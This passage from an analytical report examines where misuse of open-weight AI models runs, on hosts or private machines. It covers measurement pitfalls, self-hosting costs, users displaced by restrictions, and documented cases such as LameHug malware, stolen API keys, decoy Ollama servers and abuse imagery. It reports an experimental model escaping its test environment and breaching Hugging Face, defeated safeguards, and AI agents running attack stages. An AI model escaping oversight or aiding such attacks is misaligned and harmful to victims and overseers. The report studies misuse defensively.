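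Better detection would do little to narrow the range for overall misuse. Manski and Molinari show that uncertainty about test accuracy adds to uncertainty about the untested. If a host can only narrow its own misuse rate to between 0.04% and 0.16%, that uncertainty adds about 0.07 percentage points to a range that is already 40 points wide.

### Requests, users, tokens or harm

The rate of misuse also depends on whether users or messages are counted. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures concern distress rather than misuse, but a similar gap could arise for any rare behavior, because people who show it also send many ordinary messages.

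The difference can be in the opposite direction when a few customers send most of the traffic. *ServeGen* (2025) found that 29 of the 2,412 clients in one commercial workload sent 90 percent of the requests, so a misuse rate per request would mostly reflect those 29 clients. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that models with similar numbers of requests could differ by orders of magnitude in number of users.

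Suppose the 600,000 hosted requests came from 10,000 accounts and used 3.6 billion tokens. One spammer sent 590 of the 600 misuse requests, at 1,000 tokens each. Five people trying to break into hospital computers sent the other ten, at 100,000 tokens each. Each spam request counts as one point of harm, and each intrusion request counts as 1,000. The hosts then ban the spammer, who stops.

| Unit | Misuse before the ban | Share of hosted total | Fall in misuse after the ban |
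|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 600 | 0.1% | 98% |
| Accounts | 6 | 0.06% | 17% |
| Tokens | 1.59 million | 0.04% | 37% |
| Harm | 10,590 points | Not defined | 6% |

The same ban almost eliminates misuse by one measure and barely affects it by another. The harm points are arbitrary, and any real scale would involve disputed judgments. Criminologists have weighted each offence by the prison sentence it would normally bring, but a host often doesn't know what came of a request. A scam message could reach one person or 100,000, and the host would have the same record.

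The volume of misuse is a poor measure of harm. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The account behind a spying campaign against governments got the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many attack techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had an AI agent carry out many stages of the attack by itself.

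The formula for the overall rate works with any unit, but *s*, *h* and *u* must all use the same one. If hosts handled 60 percent of requests but 95 percent of tokens, and each misuse rate was the same in both units, the error would be 0.16 percentage points for requests and only 0.02 for tokens.

### What hosted records can establish

Some findings don't depend on self-hosted use. For example, one confirmed case of someone using a hosted open-weight model to write malware proves that this happens. A person has to confirm each case, because more than half of the flags in the detection example were false alarms. Finding no cases proves much less, because the software may have missed them or the people responsible may have used models elsewhere.

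Confirmed cases also give a minimum count. In the example, 600 confirmed requests mean at least 600 in the million, which gives the lower limit of 0.06%. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are also a minimum, for Anthropic's closed models. They were only some of the accounts the company banned for such activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because investigators had enough detail about them. The number of people behind them may be lower than 832 because one person can open several accounts, and adding up bans from several hosts could count the same person repeatedly.

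Estimating trends requires stronger assumptions. A change in the hosted rate equals the change in the overall rate only if the error, (1 − *s*) × (*h* − *u*), stays the same. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, used this kind of argument to defend the Facebook survey, which their group at Carnegie Mellon University ran. They had designed it to detect changes, and its vaccination estimates closely followed the official trend in most states. Bradley and colleagues replied in the published version of their study that the survey's error had grown from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May. The survey therefore correctly showed that vaccination was rising but exaggerated how fast.

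Hosted data could also be wrong about whether misuse is rising or falling, as the 300 relocated requests show. The overall rate can change just because the hosted share does. If that share rose from 60 to 70 percent while the hosted and non-hosted misuse rates stayed the same, the overall rate would fall from 0.26 to 0.22 percent, but the hosts would report no change. Comparisons over time also require detection to stay constant. Guru and colleagues found that the proportion of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of the study year, and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

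It is more plausible that the error in hosted data stays constant over a few days than over a year, especially if the hosts haven't changed their rules. It is least plausible just after hosts tighten their safeguards, because the new restrictions give some users a reason to leave. If hosted misuse falls then, investigators would have to find out what the users who left did next to tell whether misuse had really fallen.

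## Do monitoring and restrictions push risky users to self-hosting?

When a host starts reviewing prompts or blocking answers, people planning misuse can give up, reword their requests, switch to a less watchful host or run a model themselves. The claim that monitoring pushes risky users to self-hosting is about how many start running a model themselves because of it. People easily confuse this with the claim that misuse is more common on self-hosted models. A fraudster who has always used a small model at home adds to self-hosted misuse, but wasn't driven there by monitoring. Monitoring could also push many people to self-hosting without making misuse more common there, if most of them were doing legitimate work that filters had blocked.

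### What a risky user gains by leaving

A host has no record of what people do with a model at home, so its staff can't review their prompts and investigators can't get them from the host. Self-hosters also avoid the host's filter, such as the one DeepSeek adds to R1 on its own service. No company can close a self-hoster's account or withdraw the model, and the self-hoster can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

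These advantages only influence people who believe that hosts are watching. A user may leave a host that stores no text because they assume that every host reads everything. Others may stay with a host whose staff review flagged prompts because they have never thought about monitoring. Whether users move to self-hosting therefore depends partly on what they have heard about monitoring, which may be out of date or wrong.

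Hosts also offer some of the freedoms of self-hosting. Fireworks, for example, runs models that customers have trained further, so people who want to modify a model don't necessarily need their own hardware. Filtering varies between services. Vercel says its gateway has no built-in guardrails and leaves moderation to application developers, although the hosts behind the gateway may have their own filters.

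### Why another host may be the easier choice

OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3* (2026) lists 35 hosts for that model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. A customer who dislikes one host's rules can look for another that serves the same model, often at the same price. Switching hosts lets the customer keep using the large model without new equipment or skills.

Self-hosting takes more work than using a hosted endpoint. Vercel gives the example of tool calls, the instructions a model writes for other software. Each model family formats them differently, and if the serving software expects the wrong format, it returns them as ordinary text without reporting an error. A host normally solves this problem for its customers, but self-hosters have to notice and fix it themselves. An organisation that runs its own GPUs also needs staff to maintain them.

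Some hosted services monitor so little that people have no need to self-host. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a study by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The group tested popular Spaces, which are applications that users run on Hugging Face's cloud, and found lax safeguards against creating intimate images. Someone who wanted to make such images could have used one of these applications without installing a model.

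### What self-hosting costs

GLM 5.3, one of the leading open-weight models, has 744 billion weights. Hosts on OpenRouter most commonly charge $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for it. A user who sends eight input tokens for every output token pays an average of $1.73 per million tokens.

The model's weights take up 744 gigabytes at one byte per weight. vLLM's *GLM 5.2* specifies eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, for the previous version. JarvisLabs, which rents out GPUs, lists its own price as $4.59 per GPU per hour in *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), so eight cost $881 a day. They would cost $670 a day at the $3.49 an hour listed in Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026), and about $1,920 a day at the roughly $10 an hour that JarvisLabs reports for the largest clouds.

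The calculation also needs an estimate of how many tokens the machine can process. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* reports a peak of 852 tokens a second per GPU for GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, with the same eight-to-one mix. At that speed, eight GPUs could process about 589 million tokens a day.

| Model and daily volume | Hosted endpoint | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3, 1 million tokens | $1.73 | $881 in rent |
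| GLM 5.3, 589 million tokens | $1,021 | $881 in rent |
| GLM 4.7 Flash, 1 million tokens | $0.10 | About $0.05 in electricity, if the user already owns a suitable computer |

At one million tokens a day, renting a machine costs about 500 times as much as using a host. Renting becomes cheaper only above 508 million tokens a day, or 86 percent of the machine's capacity. Vercel's general estimate of the threshold for self-hosting was 50 million tokens a day, but at that volume GLM 5.3 would cost only $87 a day on a host.

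Renting a machine is even less attractive when compared with cheaper hosts. One host on OpenRouter listed GLM 5.3 at 18 cents per million input tokens and $2.95 per million output tokens, which averages 49 cents per million with the same mix of input and output tokens. To match that price, the rented machine would have to process about 1.8 billion tokens a day, three times its capacity.

A large organisation that owns newer chips has different costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that the biggest owners of Nvidia's B300 chips can serve GLM 5.3 for 1.8 cents per million tokens. That estimate comes from tests with programming agents, which use a different mix of tokens, so it can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. It does show that a few very large users could save money by self-hosting, whether or not anyone monitors hosted services.

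#### Occasional use

A daily rent overstates the cost for someone who needs the model only briefly. One person receiving 50 output tokens a second for an hour, with the same token mix as before, would use about 1.6 million tokens. That session would cost $2.81 on a host and $36.72 on the rented machine. Self-hosting a session every evening would cost about $12,000 more a year, which would discourage most people, but an extra $34 for one session would hardly matter to someone who expected to steal $100,000.

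Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that much to spend could afford to rent a machine. The high cost of self-hosting therefore probably keeps fewer well-funded misusers than casual ones on hosted services.

A risky user who rents a machine also gives up some of the privacy they might want, since the rental company knows who rented it and when.

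#### A small model at home

GLM 4.7 Flash has roughly 30 billion weights, which take up about 15 gigabytes at four bits each, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. On OpenRouter it costs 6 cents per million input tokens and 40 cents per million output tokens, or about 10 cents per million tokens with the eight-to-one mix of input to output. If a home computer draws 600 watts and takes half an hour to process a million tokens, it uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 5 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

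Buying a card for this purpose makes little financial sense. At the hosted price, $2,500 would pay for more than 25 billion tokens, enough for a million a day for 70 years. But many people already own a suitable card for games or video editing. Running a model privately costs them almost nothing extra, though they give up the ability of a larger model.

### How far home models trail

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card, then available for under $2,500, with the best models overall. It found that the smaller models performed as well as the best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. The true gap may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

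If that gap has held, a gaming card can now run models about as good as the best ones from between December 2025 and June 2026. Newer figures, which cover open models of all sizes, suggest they have stayed fairly close to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI put their average lag at four months, and in October it put their lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months. Those figures include models like GLM 5.3, which needs far more hardware than a gaming card, so models that run on one probably trail by more.

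The models that people can run at home can improve even when the hardware doesn't. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that fits on an Apple laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. On one widely used index, the score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The later model fits only when heavily compressed, so it may do somewhat worse in practice than its score suggests. Osman, who promotes local AI, predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that a single gaming card will run a model as good as GLM 5.2 in roughly 18 months.

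Even a gap of a few months can matter a great deal. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM 5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber tests. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. An attacker with a model from before those jumps could lack an important ability, even though the model was only months old.

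The gap matters much less for easier tasks. If a year-old model can write a convincing scam email, a scammer gains little from a newer one and can work at home. The people with the strongest incentive to self-host are those who need only a small model and own a computer that can run it, and those who can afford to rent the hardware for a large one. Someone who needs a large model but has little money has more reason to look for a host that monitors less. As small models improve, more kinds of misuse will become possible at home, where monitoring by hosts will have less effect.

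### What happened after earlier restrictions

Users' incentives can suggest who might move after a restriction, but estimating how many did requires evidence from before and after it. When police increase patrols on one street, criminologists check whether crime has moved by also counting offences in the surrounding streets before and after the change. The equivalent for open-weight models would be to measure use on other hosts and on private machines. Some hosts publish figures, but nobody counts use on private machines.

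#### Image models of real people

The best before-and-after evidence comes from Civitai, a site where people share image models. Many of its files are small add-ons that teach an existing model a particular style, character or face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 of the site's models and other files and found that 33,804 (15 percent) were designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, the great majority of them on Civitai.

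Civitai banned these models in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site faced pressure from payment processors and cited new regulation in the United States and Europe. It gave uploaders a short grace period before deleting at least 50,000 models. Other users organised an effort to copy the models to Hugging Face.

For 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a reporter traced the copies using a list of deleted models and their files' digital fingerprints, supplied by two University of Zurich researchers. The reporter looked them up in an archive that the copiers had made and found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted. That count is a minimum because the search couldn't find copies on private computers. An ordinary search of Hugging Face would have missed these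 models because the uploaders had given them generic names.

An earlier change to Civitai's rules allows a more precise comparison. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models, counting versions and copies separately, whose creators advertised uses that major sharing sites prohibit or restrict. About three-quarters were for sexual content. The collection also includes many models of copyrighted characters, so "harmful" has a broad meaning here.

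Civitai tightened its content rules on April 23, 2025. Of the models in the collection created that month, 62 percent were on an archive site with no published content policy. Nearly four-fifths of those were copied from Civitai on April 24. The timing strongly suggests that the new rules prompted the copying. But Civitai gained almost as many new models of this kind in May (446) as in April (451), so many of the creators evidently stayed.

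At the time of the study, the archive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed, which shows how easily files outlast a ban. But the number of copied models doesn't measure how many users changed their behavior, because a few hundred people can preserve files for everyone else. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to just 424 Hugging Face accounts.

Wang and colleagues also found 3,930 entries for some of these models at two commercial inference companies, which let customers generate images without downloading anything. The companies don't publish usage figures, so the researchers couldn't tell how many people used these endpoints. But a user who lost access to a model on Civitai could go to another hosted service instead of self-hosting.

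The Civitai case is only partly relevant to language models. Civitai restricted file sharing, and many people who downloaded the files were probably already running image models themselves, so the case doesn't test whether people leave a host because it monitors them. These image models are also usually small enough to run on a home computer, while the leading open language models are not. And when one host of a language model tightens its rules, people don't need to preserve the model themselves, because they can still download the same weights elsewhere.

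#### Restrictions on closed models in 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that officials had received reports of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. The administration also initially asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

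The open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose by seven percentage points between June and July. This is consistent with customers replacing models they couldn't get, but the share could have risen just as much without any restrictions. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in mid-June and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Vercel attributes the entire increase in spending on open-weight models to those two models.

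Even if the restrictions did contribute, the July figure covers only customers who moved to another hosted model. A company that switched from Fable 5 to an open model on its own servers would no longer appear in Vercel's data. In *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for controlling access to data and models, cites reporting that government pressure was pushing some developers towards open weights, because nobody can make a provider switch them off. It gives no figures for how many moved or how many of them self-hosted.

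### Hugging Face's breach logs

The clearest documented case of a restriction pushing someone to self-host involves a company defending itself. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know at first which model powered the agent. According to OpenMined, it later emerged that an experimental OpenAI model had escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation.

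Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's security team used AI models to reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events left by the attacker. The team first sent the material, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, to leading models through commercial endpoints, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

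This case is more direct evidence than the Civitai evidence that restrictions cause users to move. The same team had the same task before and after the refusal, and the company says it changed models because of the refusal. But the team made two changes at once, from closed models to an open one and from hosted services to its own machines. The refusal explains the first change but not necessarily the second, since other companies also offered GLM 5.2 and might have accepted the logs.

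The team also had a confidentiality reason to use its own machines. The logs referred to stolen credentials, and running the model internally kept those credentials and the attacker's data inside the company. Hugging Face describes this as a second benefit, so it isn't clear whether the team would have self-hosted for confidentiality alone if a hosted model had processed the logs. The company already had suitable hardware and skilled staff. A small hospital with the same logs might have had to find another host or do without AI.

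Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them. Delangue told Forlini that during an attack, defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, and can't risk having their accounts flagged. The company's written account is more cautious, saying that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. Organisations that take this advice will self-host in case a hosted model refuses their requests, which may never happen.

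OpenMined argues that the provider's problem was that it couldn't check who was asking. A defender and an attacker can submit the same malicious code, and the provider can't easily tell them apart from the text alone. OpenMined proposes that customers supply verifiable evidence of their identity, the origin of their data and their purpose, so that providers can make narrow exceptions. This might keep more defenders on hosted endpoints, but it would do little to keep attackers there, since they couldn't truthfully supply such evidence.

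Self-hosting is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, even when it starts right after a host refuses a request. A stricter filter can drive out both legitimate users and misusers, which can change the misuse rates in confusing ways. In the earlier invented example, 600 of 600,000 hosted requests and 2,000 of 400,000 self-hosted requests were misuse. Suppose a new filter causes people to move 40,000 hosted requests to their own machines, including 100 that are misuse.

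The filter pushes some misuse to self-hosting, yet the misuse rate falls from 0.1 to 0.09 percent among hosted requests and from 0.5 to 0.48 percent among self-hosted requests. The total is still 2,600 misuse requests. Both rates fall because the requests that moved had a misuse rate of 0.25 percent, which is above the original hosted rate and below the original self-hosted rate.

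## Where has misuse of open-weight models been found to run?

Investigators have found misuse of open-weight models both on hosted endpoints and on private machines. Malware aimed at the Ukrainian government in 2025 sent its requests to a hosted Qwen model, while dark-web forum users who make child sexual abuse imagery mostly run image models offline. Most other kinds of misuse have few documented cases, partly because the companies that publish the most detailed threat reports mainly monitor their own closed models.

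A case is useful here only if someone established where the model ran. Evidence can come from malware, which often contains the address of the service it contacts, or from hosts' account records. Offenders' forum posts about their tools are weaker evidence because the offenders may be mistaken or lying.

### Malware that called a hosted Qwen model

On July 10, 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, identified a wave of deceptive emails sent to executive authorities. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the emails carried an archive disguised as a ministry document. The archive contained a program called LameHug, which CERT-UA linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

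The LameHug malware got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, instead of carrying them with it as most malware does. It carried written descriptions of what its operators wanted done and sent them to the model, which returned one-line Windows commands. The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025) quotes CERT-UA's finding that the requests went through Hugging Face's hosted service. LameHug ran the commands to collect documents and information about the computer, then sent the results to the attackers, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods.

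The evidence for the location is strong because analysts had the program and could see which service it contacted. It doesn't depend on whether CERT-UA was right to attribute the program to APT28. The only gap is whose GPUs ran the model, which the address doesn't show because Hugging Face also forwards requests to other hosts.

Serious misuse does not always move to self-hosting. The attackers behind the LameHug malware used a hosted service that could read every request, even though they could have run the model on their own server. At four bits per weight, the model's 32 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card.

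They may have had little to fear from it, because a request for a command that lists a computer's hardware looks like one from an ordinary system administrator. A filter that checked each request separately would probably not have blocked it. CERT-UA found the malware by investigating emails to its targets, so it had context that a host would have lacked.

Other malware has used closed models in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that hackers had begun to deploy AI-enabled malware in active operations by November 2025. The May 2026 edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes PromptSpy, an Android program that sends Google's Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and follows the instructions it gets back. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. PromptSpy's operators had built in a way to replace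 its Gemini keys remotely, so they evidently expected to lose some.

Malware analysis is better at revealing hosted models than self-hosted ones. An analyst who finds a Hugging Face or Google address in a program can usually tell which model it used. If the program contacts an unknown server, the analyst may not be able to tell whether an open-weight model, a closed one or a person is answering.

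### Threat reports about closed models

The fullest descriptions of how hackers use AI come from companies that investigate their own customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them used its closed Claude models. The operations included Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and a campaign by a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50. Google found that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws.

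Groups like these probably have the skills to run their own models, yet they used services whose operators could catch them. Some went to considerable trouble to use these services. One Chinese group that Google tracks used software that pools several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single relay. Another tried a script that automatically registers and then cancels premium accounts.

This shows that some capable attackers accept the risk of monitoring in return for a better model. It is much weaker evidence of where they would run an open-weight model. Anyone using Claude or Gemini has to send requests to an endpoint the developer has authorised, but the same attackers could run Qwen or DeepSeek on their own server and never appear in any company's report.

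#### Signs of other models

Companies sometimes find traces of models they don't run. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. The request shows interest in an open-weight model, but not whether the group went on to use one, or whether it would have used DeepSeek's endpoint, another host or its own machines.

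OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warned that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, citing a Chinese influence operation as an example. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI learned about the wider operation because a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about it. ChatGPT had refused to help the same user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. If a more careful operator had edited the reports without AI, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

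In other cases, investigators can tell that someone used AI but not which model. Google found that criminals planning a mass attack had a script that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google has high confidence that a model helped to find and exploit the flaw, because the script had many textbook-style comments and an invented severity score. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini. It could have been another company's closed model, or an open-weight model running on a host or on the criminals' own computer.

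Criminals may not know which model they are using or who hosts it. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. According to a summary of the February 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, underground services such as Xanthorox, which sell models with their safeguards defeated, rely on commercial endpoints. A customer who moves to a criminal service may therefore still be using a mainstream host rather than a self-hosted model.

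### Stolen access to hosted models

Someone with a stolen API key can use a hosted endpoint without opening an account. The host still runs the model and may be able to read the prompts, but its records attribute those prompts to the key's owner.

Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers, not from its own systems. It points out that a stolen key can be sold, lets an attacker work at the victim's expense, and makes the activity look like the victim's.

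These cases also involved Claude, but the same method works for open-weight models. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* explains how an intruder who controls a customer's AWS identity can send prompts to models on Bedrock or sell that access to others. Bedrock's models include DeepSeek's and Qwen's, but AWS describes the technique only in general and doesn't identify cases in which intruders chose an open-weight model. Intruders have more reason to want a closed model, since they can download open weights for free, although a stolen account also saves them the cost of hardware to run the largest open models.

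After a theft, the victim may be able to prove that someone used a model thousands of times but not find out what for. AWS logs each call to a model, and the customer can look back through the last 90 days of calls. But it records prompts and answers for the customer only if the customer has turned on a separate log, and AWS notes that intruders don't commonly turn it on themselves.

### What visitors did on decoy servers

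Attackers can also use a model on someone else's exposed server instead of a commercial host. To find out what attackers do there, Elzer and colleagues built four decoys that imitated Ollama. They placed two on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network, and left them open to the internet for 84 days, until September 20, 2026. No legitimate users knew about the decoys, so every visitor was a stranger looking for exposed servers.

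None of the decoys ran a model. Two gave fixed answers to prompts. The other two could also do simple sums, repeat a word on request and keep track of which models a visitor had asked to install.

The decoy servers received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79 percent of the requests were only for information about the server, such as which models it had. Visitors typically sent a decoy two or three requests, but one address sent 63,690. Some visitors were probably security researchers, since services like Censys constantly scan the internet.

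Another 56,063 requests tried to use a model. More than half of the prompts were simple arithmetic, probably to check that the server worked. Elzer and colleagues classed only 19, about one in 3,000, as toxic, such as requests for instructions to make illegal drugs. Visitors showed more interest in models whose weights had been edited to stop them refusing requests, which they tried to download 501 times and use 165 times.

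About 9,600 requests, or 17 percent of the attempts to use a model, named one of Ollama's cloud models. Ollama forwards such requests to a hosted service, so the senders may have hoped to use the server owner's cloud account. If they had succeeded, the host would have seen the requests coming from the owner's account, as it would with a stolen key.

Many visitors attacked the computer itself, for instance by trying to read its stored passwords or install cryptocurrency-mining software. These attacks should be counted as misuse of the server rather than of the AI model it runs. One visitor, however, tried to set up a chatbot that would recruit students and researchers to a supposed AI institute, using prompts in English and Russian.

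Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use the decoys to relay attacks on third parties, but this is weak evidence that people don't do so on real servers. Someone who wanted help with a hundred fraudulent emails would have received a useless answer to the first request and left. The arithmetic questions suggest that many visitors were checking for this kind of fake. The study is good evidence that strangers look for open servers, but learning what they do with them would require a decoy with a working model.

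Real exposed servers can also reveal self-hosted misuse, such as the roleplay scenarios involving fictional children that UpGuard found.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The strongest evidence that misuse takes place on private machines concerns AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has legal permission to view and assess such material. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

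The IWF says that open models on offenders' own computers "remain the tool of choice" for making child sexual abuse material, because they have no meaningful moderation and accept any prompt. Offenders can also train them further on abuse images. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such customised models on a single dark-web forum. Customising a model this way requires its weights, so these models are good evidence that offenders use open-weight models.

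The evidence that offenders run image models offline comes mostly from what they tell one another. Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts have seen them advise against using cloud services, and some forums ban members who try. Members worry that a company could keep their prompts and trace who wrote them. They have no obvious reason to mislead one another, and their advice fits their incentives, since image models are usually small enough to run on a home computer and the penalties for being caught are severe.

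An image file can carry hidden data about the model and software that produced it, and a customised model sometimes contains the names of the images used to train it. But offenders can remove this data. The IWF also acknowledges that it cannot see much of the activity, which takes place on offline devices and in encrypted networks.

The forum rules also suggest that some offenders try hosted services, since there would be little reason to ban them if nobody used them. The IWF is describing particular dark-web communities whose members value anonymity, and other offenders may know or care less about the risks. The IWF has also found abuse images on chatbot services on the ordinary web, and warns that single applications now let people with no technical skill generate abuse material.

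People who use such an application are using a hosted model, even if its operator runs open weights on a rented machine. The operator could read the prompts but may have no interest in stopping the abuse. AI Forensics found a milder version of this problem in the image applications with lax safeguards that it tested on Hugging Face. For this kind of misuse, whether a host enforces rules may matter more than whether the model is hosted or self-hosted.

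#### What developers found on their own services

Stability AI, which develops the open-weight Stable Diffusion image models, also offers its models through its own endpoint. On that endpoint, it screens prompts, compares uploaded images with a database of known child sexual abuse material, and has moderators review flagged content and some unflagged content. According to its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, it sent 13 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such material, from April 2024 to April 2025. It received no reports of this kind of abuse from users.

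Other companies have published counts. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, gives figures for Civitai in its *Safety by Design for Generative AI Progress Reports*. Civitai lets people generate images on its site with models that other users have uploaded. Runway, which develops video models, gives its own figure in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, and Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives one for OpenAI.

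| Company | Models on its service | Period | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Its own, many of them open-weight | April 2024 to April 2025 | 13 |
| Civitai | Image models uploaded by users | Up to January 2025 | 178 |
| Runway | Its own video models | 2025 | 516 |
| OpenAI | Its own, mostly closed | January to June 2025 | 75,027 |

The table doesn't show that open-weight image models cause less abuse than ChatGPT. OpenAI has far more users than Stability AI, and its count includes images people uploaded as well as requests they made. OpenAI sent only 947 reports in the first half of 2024, and the reports alone don't show how much of the increase since then came from more abuse, more users or better detection. Stability AI says that several of its reports may concern one user, for instance someone who tried to upload more than one image. Some of its 13 reports may therefore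 involve existing photographs and no generated image.

Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, also points out that companies tick the same box on NCMEC's form for new AI-generated imagery and for known abuse images they find in data collected to train a model. One company, apparently Amazon, sent 380,000 reports in six months. A reader who took them all for reports of AI-generated images would greatly overestimate how much abuse material people are making with AI.

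The amount of misuse found on Civitai depends heavily on what is counted. The service detected more than 252,000 prompts that broke its rules and banned 17,436 accounts, but sent only 178 reports, about one for every 1,400 prompts. Most of the prompts may have been blocked before they produced an image, or may have broken rules that the reports don't cover. Even so, the number of banned accounts shows that thousands of people tried forbidden requests on a hosted service that ran open-weight models.

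Stability AI's count of 13 is consistent with the IWF's finding that offenders avoid hosted services. The count could also be low because filters deter most people, or because detection software misses most abuse. It does not measure abuse involving downloaded copies.

An investigator can't easily tell from an image where it was generated. Stability AI attaches a signed label with the model's name and version to images from its endpoint, but had not built such labels into its openly released models. A label would show that an image came from the endpoint, but people can remove labels, so an image without one could have come from the endpoint or from a private computer.

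Stability AI also has ways to learn about abuse outside its own services. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, it promises to use publicly available intelligence to understand how people abuse its models. Forum monitoring like the IWF's is likely to reveal more about the worst misuse of open-weight models than a developer's own logs.

### Why the cases don't give proportions

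Each way of finding misuse detects it more easily in some locations than in others. A host can discover misuse only on its own service. Police who seize a suspect's computer are likely to find a model stored on it, but may find little trace of a hosted service if the suspect has deleted the history. People who monitor forums learn about offenders who post there, and internet scans find servers whose owners left them publicly accessible.

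Suppose 1,000 people misuse open-weight models on hosts and another 1,000 misuse them on their own machines. If hosts identify 100 of the first group and police find 10 of the second, 91 percent of the known cases will be hosted, although the two groups are the same size. If instead the hosts keep no text and identify only two people, and police identify 50 by seizing their computers, 96 percent of the known cases will be self-hosted.

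Companies acknowledge the first of these biases. Anthropic wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, its report on a Chinese campaign, that "we only have visibility into Claude usage" (quoted by the security blog mbgsec, 2025). It added that the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models. That may be true of other closed models, where attackers face similar monitoring, but it is less certain for open-weight models run on private machines without any monitoring.

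*Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If so, the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied under-represent them. But sophisticated attackers also appear in Anthropic's later report, so some either didn't expect to be caught or thought Claude was worth the risk, though these cases don't show how many others avoided Claude.

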